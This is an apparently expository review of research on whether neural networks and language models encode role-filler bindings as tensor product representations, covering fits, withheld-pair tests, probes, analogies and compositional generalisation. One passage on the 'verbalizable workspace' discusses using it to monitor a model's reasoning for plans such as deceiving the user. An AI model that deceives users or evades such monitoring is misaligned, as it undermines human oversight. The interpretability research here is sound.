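The baseline is also easier to beat when each token has its own vector, as in GPT-OSS and the standard transformer. The vector for "spy" is at the second word's position regardless of what it encodes, so the model could put the words in order even if each fitted vector identified only its own word. Beating the baseline would still be evidence against atomic pair encoding, because the word's code would have to carry over to a new role, but it would be weaker evidence that the vector binds the word to that role. The evidence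 is clearer for the recurrent networks, the bottleneck transformer and the full stops, where one vector has to encode several items in order.

### Encouraging the network to share dimensions

If a decomposition network has room for unrelated codes, it may learn them even when the target model binds systematically. It would then fail on new pairs, and the failure would reveal nothing about the target model. Using smaller filler and role vectors would help, but if they were too small, they couldn't capture the target model's structure. McCoy and colleagues keep the vectors large and add a penalty, called L₂,₁ regularisation, for using many dimensions:

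loss = mean squared error + λ · L₂,₁(F) + λ · L₂,₁(R)

F is a matrix with the filler vectors as its columns, and R is the same for the role vectors. Each row therefore holds one dimension's values for all the fillers or all the roles. For a matrix M,

L₂,₁(M) = Σₖ √(Σᵢ Mₖᵢ²)

This adds up the lengths of the rows. For example, suppose one filler vector has length 3 and another has length 4. The table compares giving each filler its own dimension with having both share one dimension.

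| Filler vectors | Rows of F | L₂,₁ penalty | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 25 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 0) | (3, 4) and (0, 0) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 25 |

A penalty on the sum of squares would be the same for both arrangements, but the L₂,₁ penalty is lower for the shared dimension. L₂,₁ also pushes a row towards zero equally strongly however short the row is, whereas the push from a squared penalty weakens as the row shrinks. L₂,₁ therefore tends to remove entirely any dimension that does little to reduce the error.

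The penalty doesn't apply to W, so the decomposition network could avoid most of the penalty without sharing any dimensions, by making its filler and role vectors tiny and W correspondingly large. The method therefore needs to be tested in practice.

McCoy and colleagues chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by testing values on some of the withheld pairs, and kept the others for the final test. With the letter networks, for instance, they chose λ using B and E, then ran the final test on A, C, D and F. The table shows accuracy on the pairs used for tuning, in the cases where the penalty made the most difference.

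| Target model | Task or input | Withheld pairs per example | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| GRU | Interleaving | 2 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Bottleneck transformer | Interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27b | Noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
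| GPT-OSS | Arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS | Syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS | Python programs | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |

(The original table labels the three noun-list rows as sentences, but the description of the method says that the tuning used lists, and only the lists had five withheld positions.)

For the MLPs, the standard transformers and GPT-OSS's three sentence tasks, accuracy was 100% without any penalty. For the noun lists, the fits failed completely without the penalty and succeeded with it. This is probably because the vectors in the noun-list fits had enough dimensions to store every pair separately, while those in the letter fits didn't quite have enough.

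### A check on encoders with known codes

To validate the test, McCoy and colleagues applied it to two artificial encoders. One built a TPR from random vectors, so its binding was systematic. The other gave each role-filler pair its own random vector and summed the vectors for the pairs in a list. The researchers trained only the transformer decoders, because training the encoders might have made the second encoder's pair vectors more alike. The decoders learned to copy lists from the encoders' fixed vectors with over 99% accuracy in all ten runs for each encoder.

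The decomposition network fitted both encoders well on lists that contained only familiar pairs. On lists with withheld pairs, it generalised strongly for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the atomic one. A decomposition network can therefore reach high substitution accuracy on a target model that has no systematic binding, so the earlier fits couldn't settle whether binding was systematic. The atomic encoder's failure also shows that the withheld-pair test can give a negative result.

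These two encoders are opposite extremes, however, and a trained network could lie between them, with codes that partly follow a rule and partly depend on the particular pair. Repeating the check on encoders that mix the two in known proportions would show how much systematic structure a given score implies.

### Results for the trained networks

Most of the trained networks passed the test. For the letter networks, average accuracy on lists with several withheld pairs was well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% in some combinations even with four withheld pairs, but varied a lot between runs in others.

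The exception was the standard transformer that interleaved letters, which is surprising because accuracy on its tuning pairs had been perfect. Tuning on those pairs showed no benefit from a penalty, so the final fits didn't use one, which may explain the result. The tuning pairs were also in second and fifth position, while the final test pairs were in first, third, fourth and sixth. The transformer may encode some positions less systematically than others, or the unpenalised fits may have generalised badly to the final test pairs. Repeating the final test with a penalty would help to separate these explanations.

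Decoding from the full stops worked well in all seven language models, both for lists of five nouns and for sentences with two clauses. Accuracy was far above the baseline at every depth tested, except in the first layer, where some models were at or below it. I think this is the best evidence that large models bind words to positions systematically, because a decoder has to recover the order of several nouns from one vector, and the baseline for five withheld nouns is under 1%.

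GPT-OSS did much better than the baseline on all six of its tasks except arithmetic. Even on the tuning pairs, arithmetic reached only 43%, below the 50% baseline and well below the two-thirds that random placement could achieve. This might mean that GPT-OSS doesn't encode numbers with a general rule, but the test was also unusually hard. McCoy and colleagues withheld three digits from each position, so the decomposition network saw only seven digits there, compared with 280 nouns in each position of the noun lists. Seven digits may be too few to learn how a position changes a digit's code, even if GPT-OSS has a consistent rule.

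Zhang and McCoy also withheld pairs in an exploratory experiment and found that their fits generalised to examples containing those pairs. This is useful support from a separate study, although the two studies share an author and use essentially the same method.

McCoy and colleagues withheld only pairs whose fillers were letters, digits or nouns, so their evidence for a general rule does not extend to other kinds of filler, such as verbs and adjectives. A network might also use a general rule and still make small adjustments for particular pairs, perhaps common ones. McCoy and colleagues allow for this, concluding that the networks encode systematic pairings either instead of or in addition to atomic concepts.

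### Whether the tuning weakens the evidence

One could reasonably object that choosing λ by how well the fit generalises to withheld pairs selects decomposition networks that look systematic, so perhaps it is unsurprising that they do well on other withheld pairs.

I don't think this objection is very serious. The penalty pushes the decomposition network toward a compact rule, but it can't make the target model's codes follow one. If the codes for A in first position and C in third were unrelated to the codes for other pairs, the network couldn't predict them at any value of λ. The failed fits on the atomic encoder show this.

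Most of the full-stop results also involved no tuning on the model being tested. McCoy and colleagues tried different values of λ on one layer each of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, then used 0.001 for all seven models, at every layer, and for both sentences and lists. The four models not used for tuning also generalised well.

Because of the tuning, the result shows only that at least one TPR that fits the network closely also predicts codes withheld from fitting. This is enough to show systematic structure in the target model's vectors, but not every closely fitting TPR generalises, as the 0% scores without a penalty show.

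The evidence for systematic binding and the evidence from surgery come from different fits. McCoy and colleagues used the penalty only in the withheld-pair experiments. When they edited the full stops after noun lists, they used codes from decomposition networks of the same size but with no penalty, and those networks may well have stored a separate code for each pair. Surgery with the regularised fits, using codes for withheld pairs, would test in one experiment whether the codes follow a general rule and whether editing them changes the output as predicted.

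## Checking the result against analogies, probes and rival accounts of binding

Every test so far depends on a fitted decomposition network, so a weakness in the fitting could affect all of them. Analogies provide a check that needs no fitting. If a network's vectors are TPRs, adding and subtracting them should give predictable results.

### Why a TPR produces analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Zhang and McCoy show that TPRs predict similar equations for whole structures. Let [3 5 0] stand for a network's vector for the list 3 5 0. If the vectors are linearly transformed TPRs, then

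[3 5 0] = code(first: 3) + code(second: 5) + code(third: 0) + b

[3 1 0] = code(first: 3) + code(second: 1) + code(third: 0) + b

Subtracting the second vector from the first cancels b and the two pairs that the lists share:

[3 5 0] − [3 1 0] = code(second: 5) − code(second: 1)

The 3 and the 0 cancel, so the same difference should turn a 1 in second position into a 5 in any other list. Adding it to [2 1 7] gives [2 5 7].

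Zhang and McCoy tested this on their recurrent networks, changing up to three numbers in each list of six. The correct list had the closest vector 99.2% of the time. They kept the input lists among the possible answers, which made the test stricter than the original tests on word vectors.

They also calculated the difference from the decomposition network alone, as W · flatten((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), where r₂ is the vector for second position. This worked at least as well as using three real vectors, both for lists and for 44,468 analogies between sentences. This may be because each real vector includes a remainder that the TPR doesn't capture and the calculated difference leaves out. In the embedding model ModernBERT, real differences for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the calculated difference, where 1 means the same direction.

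Like constituent surgery, these analogies test only whether the codes add up, so atomic pair encoding would pass as well.

### Analogies that hold under only some role schemes

Analogies between sentences of different lengths can also reveal something about roles. In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues built analogies that should hold under some role schemes and fail under others. One example is

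"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

| Role scheme | What remains on the left | What remains on the right | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | "now" in third position | "now" in third position | Yes |
| Bag-of-words | "now" | "now" | Yes |
| Right-to-left | "now", plus "I" and "see" in new roles, minus both in their old roles | "now", plus "you" and "know" in new roles, minus both in their old roles | No |

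Under right-to-left roles, adding "now" moves the other words one place further from the end, so their codes no longer cancel.

McCoy and colleagues tried such analogies on the four sentence encoders that had looked much like bags of words. The table shows the average distance between the two sides of an analogy, divided by the average distance between vectors in the analogy set. Each row covers the analogies for one role scheme, and smaller numbers mean the analogies hold better.

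| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | SST | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Right-to-left | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Bidirectional | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Tree-position | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

All four encoders did worst on the bag-of-words analogies. A true bag-of-words encoding would satisfy every analogy in the table, so their vectors must contain some information about structure. Skip-thought had the largest gap between its best and worst scores, even though the fits had given almost no sign of structure in its vectors.

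McCoy and colleagues read the low bidirectional scores as a sign of bidirectional roles (or tree-position roles, in the case of SST). But the bidirectional analogies are also the easiest to satisfy, because any analogy that holds under bidirectional roles must also hold under left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles, which use less of the positional information. The better evidence is that the distances grow when an analogy requires the encoder to ignore some of that information. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the encoders have a weak notion of structure, but that information unrelated to structure largely drowns it out.

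### Reading out a feature and rebuilding a vector

Researchers more often look for structure with linear probes, which are classifiers that predict one property of the input, such as the subject of a sentence, from weighted sums of a vector's entries. If a probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the information may take up only a small part of the vector, and the probe doesn't show what the rest contains.

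A decomposition network works in the opposite direction, starting from the role-filler pairs. It has to rebuild every entry of the vector, so any variation that the pairs don't explain counts as error. McCoy and colleagues describe this as the difference between finding structural information in vectors and analysing the structure of vectors.

Even a close reconstruction can miss a feature that matters to the network but causes little variation, because that feature hardly affects the reconstruction error. A probe for the feature could still find it.

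### Building other tools from one fit

Zhang and McCoy connect the two approaches by deriving probes from a decomposition network, with no further training:

1. Subtract b from the network's vector.
2. Multiply the result by an approximate inverse of W to recover the table of tensor products.
3. Unbind the role of interest, such as subject.
4. Choose the filler whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

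The first three steps and the dot products are linear, so they combine into the weights of a single linear probe. The second step is the hardest to justify. For the simple recurrent networks and GRUs, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the network's vector has only 256, so W has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy use an approximation that limits the influence of directions W nearly erases. This approximation often works, but they don't give a principled explanation of why.

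The table compares some of these constructed probes with probes trained in the usual way.

| Target model | What the probe predicts | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| GRU, copying | First number | 100% | 100% |
| GRU, copying | Last number | 95.0% | 90.2% |
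| GRU, reversing | First number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| GRU, reversing | Last number | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, reversing | First number | 65.9% | 75.6% |

The constructed probes mostly do well where the trained ones do, and badly where they do. (In the last row the constructed probe wins by ten points. Both probes are linear, so the trained one can't have been the best possible.)

The reversing GRU reverses every test list correctly, so its vector must contain the first number, yet neither probe can recover that number reliably. In both tasks, the numbers that are hardest to recover from the GRU are among the last its decoder outputs. This pattern resembles the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found, which a TPR can describe even though linear unbinding fails. Such a code would explain why the decoder still works almost perfectly with the fitted vectors.

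Zhang and McCoy also constructed sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents each vector using a few active features from a large set, then rebuilds the vector from them. Theirs had one feature for each of the 159 filler-role pairs in the sentences (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). Feature quality in the table is the probability that a feature is more active for a sentence that contains its pair than for one that doesn't, so chance is 50%. The figures are averages over six models.

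| Sparse autoencoder | R² | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 0.98 | 89% |
| Trained with labels | 0.98 | 99% |
| Constructed from the TPR fit | 0.96 | 99% |

The version trained with labels is the fairer comparison, because the decomposition network was also given the pairs in each sentence. Feature quality is better evidence for the TPR hypothesis than the R² of the constructed version. For the language model Qwen3-8B, that R² was 0.99, although the TPR fit itself reached only 0.71. The autoencoder receives the real vector as input, so its 159 features can pass on variation that the pairs don't explain.

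The fourth tool was activation patching. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor". Copying in the right vector from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" changes the answer to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from "actor" to "linguist" in the subject role and added it to the existing vector. They tried this at every layer and token in three language models, and the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at more than 0.999. Many patches probably do nothing under either method, which makes agreement easier, but the calculated changes also had to reproduce the effects of the patches that work.

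All four tools rely mostly on the same property, that the codes for the pairs add together, so they aren't four independent confirmations of systematic binding. The constructed probes for subjects and objects share one set of filler vectors, which Zhang and McCoy take as a hint that the model's own codes share structure. But those vectors had at least 128 entries for 82 fillers, and the role vectors had four entries for three roles, so the probes could have fitted unrelated codes too. Zhang and McCoy's experiment with withheld pairs is better evidence on whether the codes share structure. The derivations show that one equation can account for results that researchers obtained with separate methods.

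### Probes with a tensor product inside

Lee and colleagues built the tensor product into the probe that they used on OthelloGPT, which had learned from 20 million games. The probe turns one of the model's vectors into a table B and scores every combination of a square and a state:

score = r · (B f)

Here r is the vector for the square and f is the vector for its state. The prediction is the state with the highest score.

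To check whether OthelloGPT uses this information, Lee and colleagues changed the state of one or more squares in the table and converted the change back into an edit to the model's vectors. The model then predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. However, edits based on ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The experiment shows that the encoded board affects the model's moves, but not that the encoding has the form of a TPR.

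A probe designed around systematic binding can succeed on codes that don't have it, so accurate decoding is weak evidence of such binding. One baseline, atomic pair encoding, gave each combination of square and state its own random vector and encoded a board as the sum of these vectors. A tensor product probe still reached 99% accuracy on it.

The square vectors that the probe learned are more informative. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, well above the figure for the random codes. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes. This suggests that the model's codes for different squares are related, as one would expect if it had reusable vectors for squares. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT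 computes tensor products or stores the board as a TPR.

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, used a different binding scheme, Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute. They assigned a random vector to each of 2,996 concepts, with 4,096 entries that are all 1 or −1. They then encoded an input such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" as

sign(denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso)

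The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and "sign" turns each entry of the total back into 1 or −1. A neural network learned to produce this code from a compressed version of a language model's vectors. Multiplying the code by "denmark" undoes the first binding, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The result is an approximate copy of "krone".

Bronzini and colleagues trained this network on about 396,000 inputs and tested it on sentences of the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso". They report that the network consistently recovered meaningful concepts across different language models, often with less noise than sparse autoencoders. They also used it to track which concepts a model encodes before and after it answers a question.

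This is weaker evidence about how language models bind information. The researchers chose the bound code, and a neural network might be able to construct it from vectors that encode the words in some other way. The code also binds words to each other rather than to roles. Because denmark ⊙ krone equals krone ⊙ denmark, the code can't record which word is the country and which is the currency. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their main method, which only maps the model's vectors to the code, can't test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

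### Binding with tags

A language model might also bind items without multiplying anything. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model gives items that belong together the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", "Alice" and "Paris" would share one tag, and "Bob" and "Rome" another. To work out where Bob lives, the model would look for the place with Bob's tag.

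Feng and Steinhardt confirmed two predictions of this account. The first is that replacing the vector for "Paris" with the vector for another city with the same tag makes the model place Alice in the new city. The second is that the model still places Alice in Paris after the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are swapped, because each tag moves with its vector.

A TPR could make the same predictions, since the tag could be a role that multiplies the content. The real alternative is a model that simply adds the tag to the content, so that the vector for "Paris" is paris + tag₁. This stops working when one vector has to hold both places:

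(paris + tag₁) + (rome + tag₂) = (paris + tag₂) + (rome + tag₁)

Added tags can solve the binding problem only if the items have separate vectors, as tokens in a transformer do. So they can't explain how a recurrent network's final state or the vector for a full stop encodes several items in order.

The two accounts differ on how a single item's representation changes when its content changes. In the earlier example, cat was (2, 1) and dog was (0, 3). With added tags, changing "cat" to "dog" adds (−2, 2), whatever the tag. With a TPR, the same change adds a matrix with rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in first position, but rows (−2, −2) and (2, 2) in second position.

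A close fit can't settle this disagreement, because a linearly transformed TPR can reproduce added tags. If every filler vector and every role vector includes an extra entry equal to 1, the table of products contains the original entries of both vectors, and W can add them together. Added tags would also pass the withheld-pair test, since the code for a new pair is the sum of two known vectors. The results for the standard transformers, where each vector seems to hold a single letter, are therefore compatible with either account. Fitting a purely additive model, with one vector for each filler and one for each role, to the same data would show whether multiplication improves the fit.

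### Several ways to retrieve an item

The TPR hypothesis describes how vectors encode items, but not how a model finds the one it needs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this second question in nine language models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran a model on two inputs:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
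- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the vector for the last token of the second input into the model's run on the first input. The model's new answer depends on what information in the copied vector it uses to find the item.

| Retrieval mechanism | What the copied vector refers to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second person in the list | jam |
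| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| No effect from the copied vector | | tea |

The reflexive mechanism seems odd at first, but these models can only pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include "tea", so a model asked who loves tea can't find Tim by looking for a name that carries "tea" with it. It needs a direct pointer to "Tim". (An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied vector already contained the finished answer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test to rule this out.)

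The models used a mixture of all three mechanisms. With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer when the relevant group was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position correctly predicted the answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the expected position, which suggests that the model represents position only roughly there. An account combining the three mechanisms predicted the model's output probabilities with 95% agreement.

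If unbinding were exact, a model would retrieve an item from the middle of a list as reliably as one from the start. The errors are still compatible with a TPR if neighbouring positions have similar role vectors, because unbinding one position would then also retrieve items from adjacent positions. The lexical mechanism is harder to explain with roles based only on position, since the model retrieves "ale" through "Ann". A TPR would need a role such as "loved by Ann", much like Smolensky's role "stands before b".

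McCoy and colleagues reasonably see this kind of research as addressing a different question from theirs. But their noun lists had at most five items, and earlier studies also found that the positional mechanism worked well with only two or three groups. Repeating the substitution test with 20 groups would show whether fits based on position also get worse in the middle of the list.

### Roles in the verbalizable workspace

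In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues identified a part of language models' vectors that people can read as words, and called it a workspace. For each word in the vocabulary, their method, the J-lens, finds a direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that word. The workspace accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the vectors, but swapping concepts within it can change the model's behaviour.

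Researchers have proposed using the workspace to monitor a model's internal reasoning before it responds. But "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts, so a monitor would also need information about who plans to deceive whom. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace contains this information.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person was the agent (who acts) in some sentences and the patient (who is acted on) in others. The sentences also varied in word order and construction, so that position alone didn't determine the role. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the role from the vector at the end of the sentence (chance was 50%).

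| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part with as many dimensions as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace contained less information about roles than a random part of the vector with the same number of dimensions. Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that multiply entries together, in case the workspace contained tensor products that a linear probe would miss, but these probes did no better.

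They then tested whether binding depends on the workspace by removing the ten most active workspace directions at the token for the person in question. Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy at identifying the agent fell from 99% to 74%, while its recall of the people in the sentence held up. Removing random directions did almost no damage. Removing the workspace directions barely changed Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, but its recall also fell, so the damage may not have been specific to binding. Binding therefore seems to depend on the workspace in at least one model, even though the probes could hardly read roles from it.

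Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the vectors along directions associated with roles and found that this affected binding no more than the control edits did. This is weak evidence, because their editing method failed a separate check of its strength in all three models.

These results don't conflict with the TPR fits, which rebuild the whole vector. Most of the variation lies outside the workspace, where the probes found clear information about roles.

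The probes also failed in a way that a TPR could partly explain. If the doctor and the nurse exchange roles, the TPR at the end of the sentence changes by

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

before the linear map. The change depends on the two people as well as on the roles, so a linear probe trained on doctors and nurses has no particular reason to work on drivers and passengers. When Dawlah and colleagues tested probes on a pair of people left out of training, accuracy on the whole vector was only 28%. A TPR can explain why the probe didn't transfer, but not why it did so much worse than chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the way they set up the test.

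Still, a decomposition network could fit most of a vector closely and miss the workspace. Fitting a network to the workspace alone would test the bag-of-concepts account directly. If the account is right, bag-of-words roles should fit the workspace about as well as roles for agent and patient.

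## What a good or poor fit says about compositionality

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues took their close fits as evidence that recurrent networks can learn compositional representations. "Compositional" can mean at least three things here:

- Structure: the network's vectors consist of parts combined by a general rule.
- Processing: the network's operations build those parts and work on them.
- Generalisation: the network can handle combinations of familiar parts that it never met in training.

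Together with the withheld-pair tests, good fits are strong evidence of tensor product structure in most of the networks studied. A poor fit is weaker evidence against that structure, because it may rule out only the roles that researchers tried. Even where the structure is present, the network does not necessarily process information or generalise compositionally.

### How networks build and use the vectors

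McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks build these vectors, how later parts of the network process them, and how the structure arises during training.

A network could encode its input compositionally and still answer without going through the intermediate steps. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. They converted a model's intermediate vectors into words to see whether the answer to the first step appeared. When Llama 3 (3B) translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word, but when it gave a director's year of birth, the director's name didn't appear, even when the year was right.

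The model tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's vector nearly gave the answer's vector. Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy. The director's name could have been present in a form that the method can't read, although a second method gave similar results. Combining two steps is different from binding a word to a role, and a perfect TPR of the question would be compatible with answering it either with or without the intermediate answer.

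### Failures on new combinations

In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made errors when it appeared as an object. A TPR should make such sentences easy, since they only put a familiar filler in a familiar role.

*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of the 21 categories in Kim and Linzen's benchmark, COGS, as new words in existing structures. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds structures that never occur in training, such as relative clauses. These pose a different challenge because a new structure may need a role for which the network has never learned a vector.

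Models have become far more capable since 2020, but Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe them as able to solve superhuman tasks yet still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They also trained it inside a harness, a program that controls what text the model sees and lets it call other copies of the model on small pieces.

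Without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the harness, its results on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones. Each call gave the model a familiar kind of problem, and the program did much of the combining of answers. A system can therefore generalise compositionally even if the network inside it does so less reliably by itself.

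In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) ran an experiment closer to the hedgehog case. People and language models learned the invented verb "blorked" from active sentences, with one group of nouns as subjects and another as objects. The experiment tested whether they could put the same nouns in the right places in passive sentences, which would be easy for a system with a general rule linking the two forms.

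In one version, the subjects were white things and the objects were red things, a pairing that fits no existing English verb. Every model was reliably less accurate on passive sentences than on active ones, while people showed no reliable drop. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models succeeded only when "blorked" could take a meaning like that of an existing verb, as when the subjects were people and the objects were beverages. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

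Results also depend on how the test is built. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) used tasks that apply several operations in sequence. When the training set contained no equivalent sequences, scores on new sequences fell to near zero for models that answered without intermediate steps. Some earlier successes may therefore have come from overlap between training and test problems.

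### Structure that forms only for familiar combinations

McCoy and colleagues recognise that these failures seem to conflict with their results. They suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for combinations in its training data, and illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec, the model behind the "king" and "queen" analogy.

Word2vec is a lookup table with a separate vector for each word. Nothing in its design makes related words have related vectors, so any pattern among them must come from training. Suppose "king" − "man" + "woman" gives "queen" after ordinary training. If the training text had never included "queen", training would not have given that word's vector the right values, and the equation would fail even if the other vectors were as orderly as before.

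This possibility is consistent with the withheld-pair tests, because the target models had trained on the pairs that the decomposition networks never saw.

The thought experiment shows only that structure and poor generalisation can occur together. A recurrent network or a transformer isn't a lookup table, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. It processes "hedgehog" with the same weights wherever the word appears, so it will produce some vector for "hedgehog" as an object, and that vector needn't be arbitrary. We don't know how close it would be to the one the rule predicts.

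To test whether the encoder or the decoder causes a failure, researchers could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit a TPR to its vectors, and calculate the missing code. If the decoder succeeded with the calculated vector but failed with the network's own, the encoder would be the cause. If it failed with both, the decoder might never have learned to use that code.

### Why a good code may not be enough

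The decoder's part in this is worth taking seriously, because even well-structured representations can limit what a simple learner can do with new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved this in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* for representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

An idealised TPR meets this condition. The dot product of two TPRs is

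Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ · f′ⱼ)(rᵢ · r′ⱼ)

where f and r are the fillers and roles of one structure, and f′ and r′ are those of the other. If all filler vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the role vectors, this sum is the number of role-filler pairs that the structures share.

Lippl and Stachenfeld keep the representation fixed and train only a readout. For an input with components z₁ and z₂, the readout's answer takes the form

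answer = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + g₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term lets the readout learn any answer for a combination seen in training. For a new combination that term is missing, so the readout can only add up one value for each component. This is enough to learn addition, but not to work out that A matches C from examples in which A matches B and B matches C. Whether two items match depends on both together and isn't a sum of separate values.

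Even when a sum would work, the readout can partly memorise the training combinations or rely on accidental correlations in the data. Lippl and Stachenfeld saw the same patterns in several kinds of image-processing network. The theorem applies less directly to networks whose representations change substantially during training.

The same arithmetic shows how the hedgehog failure could occur with a perfect TPR. If the subject and object roles are at right angles, so are the two codes for "hedgehog", because

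(hedgehog · hedgehog)(subject · object) = 0

If a linear readout starts with all its weights at zero and is never trained on "hedgehog" as an object, it may not learn to recognise that combination. When the other filler vectors are orthogonal to "hedgehog", training leaves the readout's weights at zero in the direction needed to detect "hedgehog" in the object role. A decoder that first unbinds the object and then compares the result with a single "hedgehog" vector used for all roles would avoid this problem. Whether a network generalises can therefore depend on whether both its code and its decoder reuse fillers across roles.

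More varied training data may improve compositional generalisation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost 27% to 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. Adding more data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, but training on more varied concepts improved generalisation, even with the same amount of data.

### Three positions on symbols and networks

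Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what the success of neural networks means for symbolic theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues describe three positions. The last two columns of the table show how a supporter of each would probably interpret the fits.

| Position | Main claim | A close fit | What the fit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | Theories of cognition can do without symbols | A convenient summary of simple cases | Part of the real mechanism |
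| Implementational | A network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one | Evidence of the symbol system inside | Noise, or details of the hardware |
| Limitivist | Networks approach symbol systems in the limit, but in practice only approximate them | Evidence of approximate symbols that affect behaviour | A real departure from symbols, possibly a useful one |

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. They argue that networks with no built-in symbols still develop symbolic structure and depend on it, contrary to the eliminative position. They also argue that this structure is only approximate, contrary to the implementational position. For example, their edits to GPT-OSS worked 90% of the time on average, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly to every edit.

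The argument against elimination is the stronger of the two. An edit can also fail because the decomposition network estimated a code slightly wrongly, even if the target model's own code is exact. Some of the small networks, such as the GRUs that reversed letters, are very close to exact.

McCoy and colleagues also leave open which limit they mean. Networks might come closer to symbol systems with more training, more computation, greater numerical precision or less noise. This ambiguity makes limitivism hard to test, but each version implies a prediction. If the limit is training, for instance, the fits should improve as training goes on. Researchers could check this on Pythia, a family of models designed for studying how they change with training and size.

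Departures from exact symbols could be an advantage, since they might let one network handle both the rule-governed parts of language and the parts that are matters of degree. Even a network that implemented symbols exactly could differ from a conventional program, because it might tolerate some kinds of damage better and could learn by small adjustments to its weights.

The fits also bear somewhat on whether people are born with symbols. Nobody built roles or fillers into these networks, so such structure can come from learning. However, language models learn from text written by people, who may be symbolic systems themselves, and they train on far more language than a child hears.

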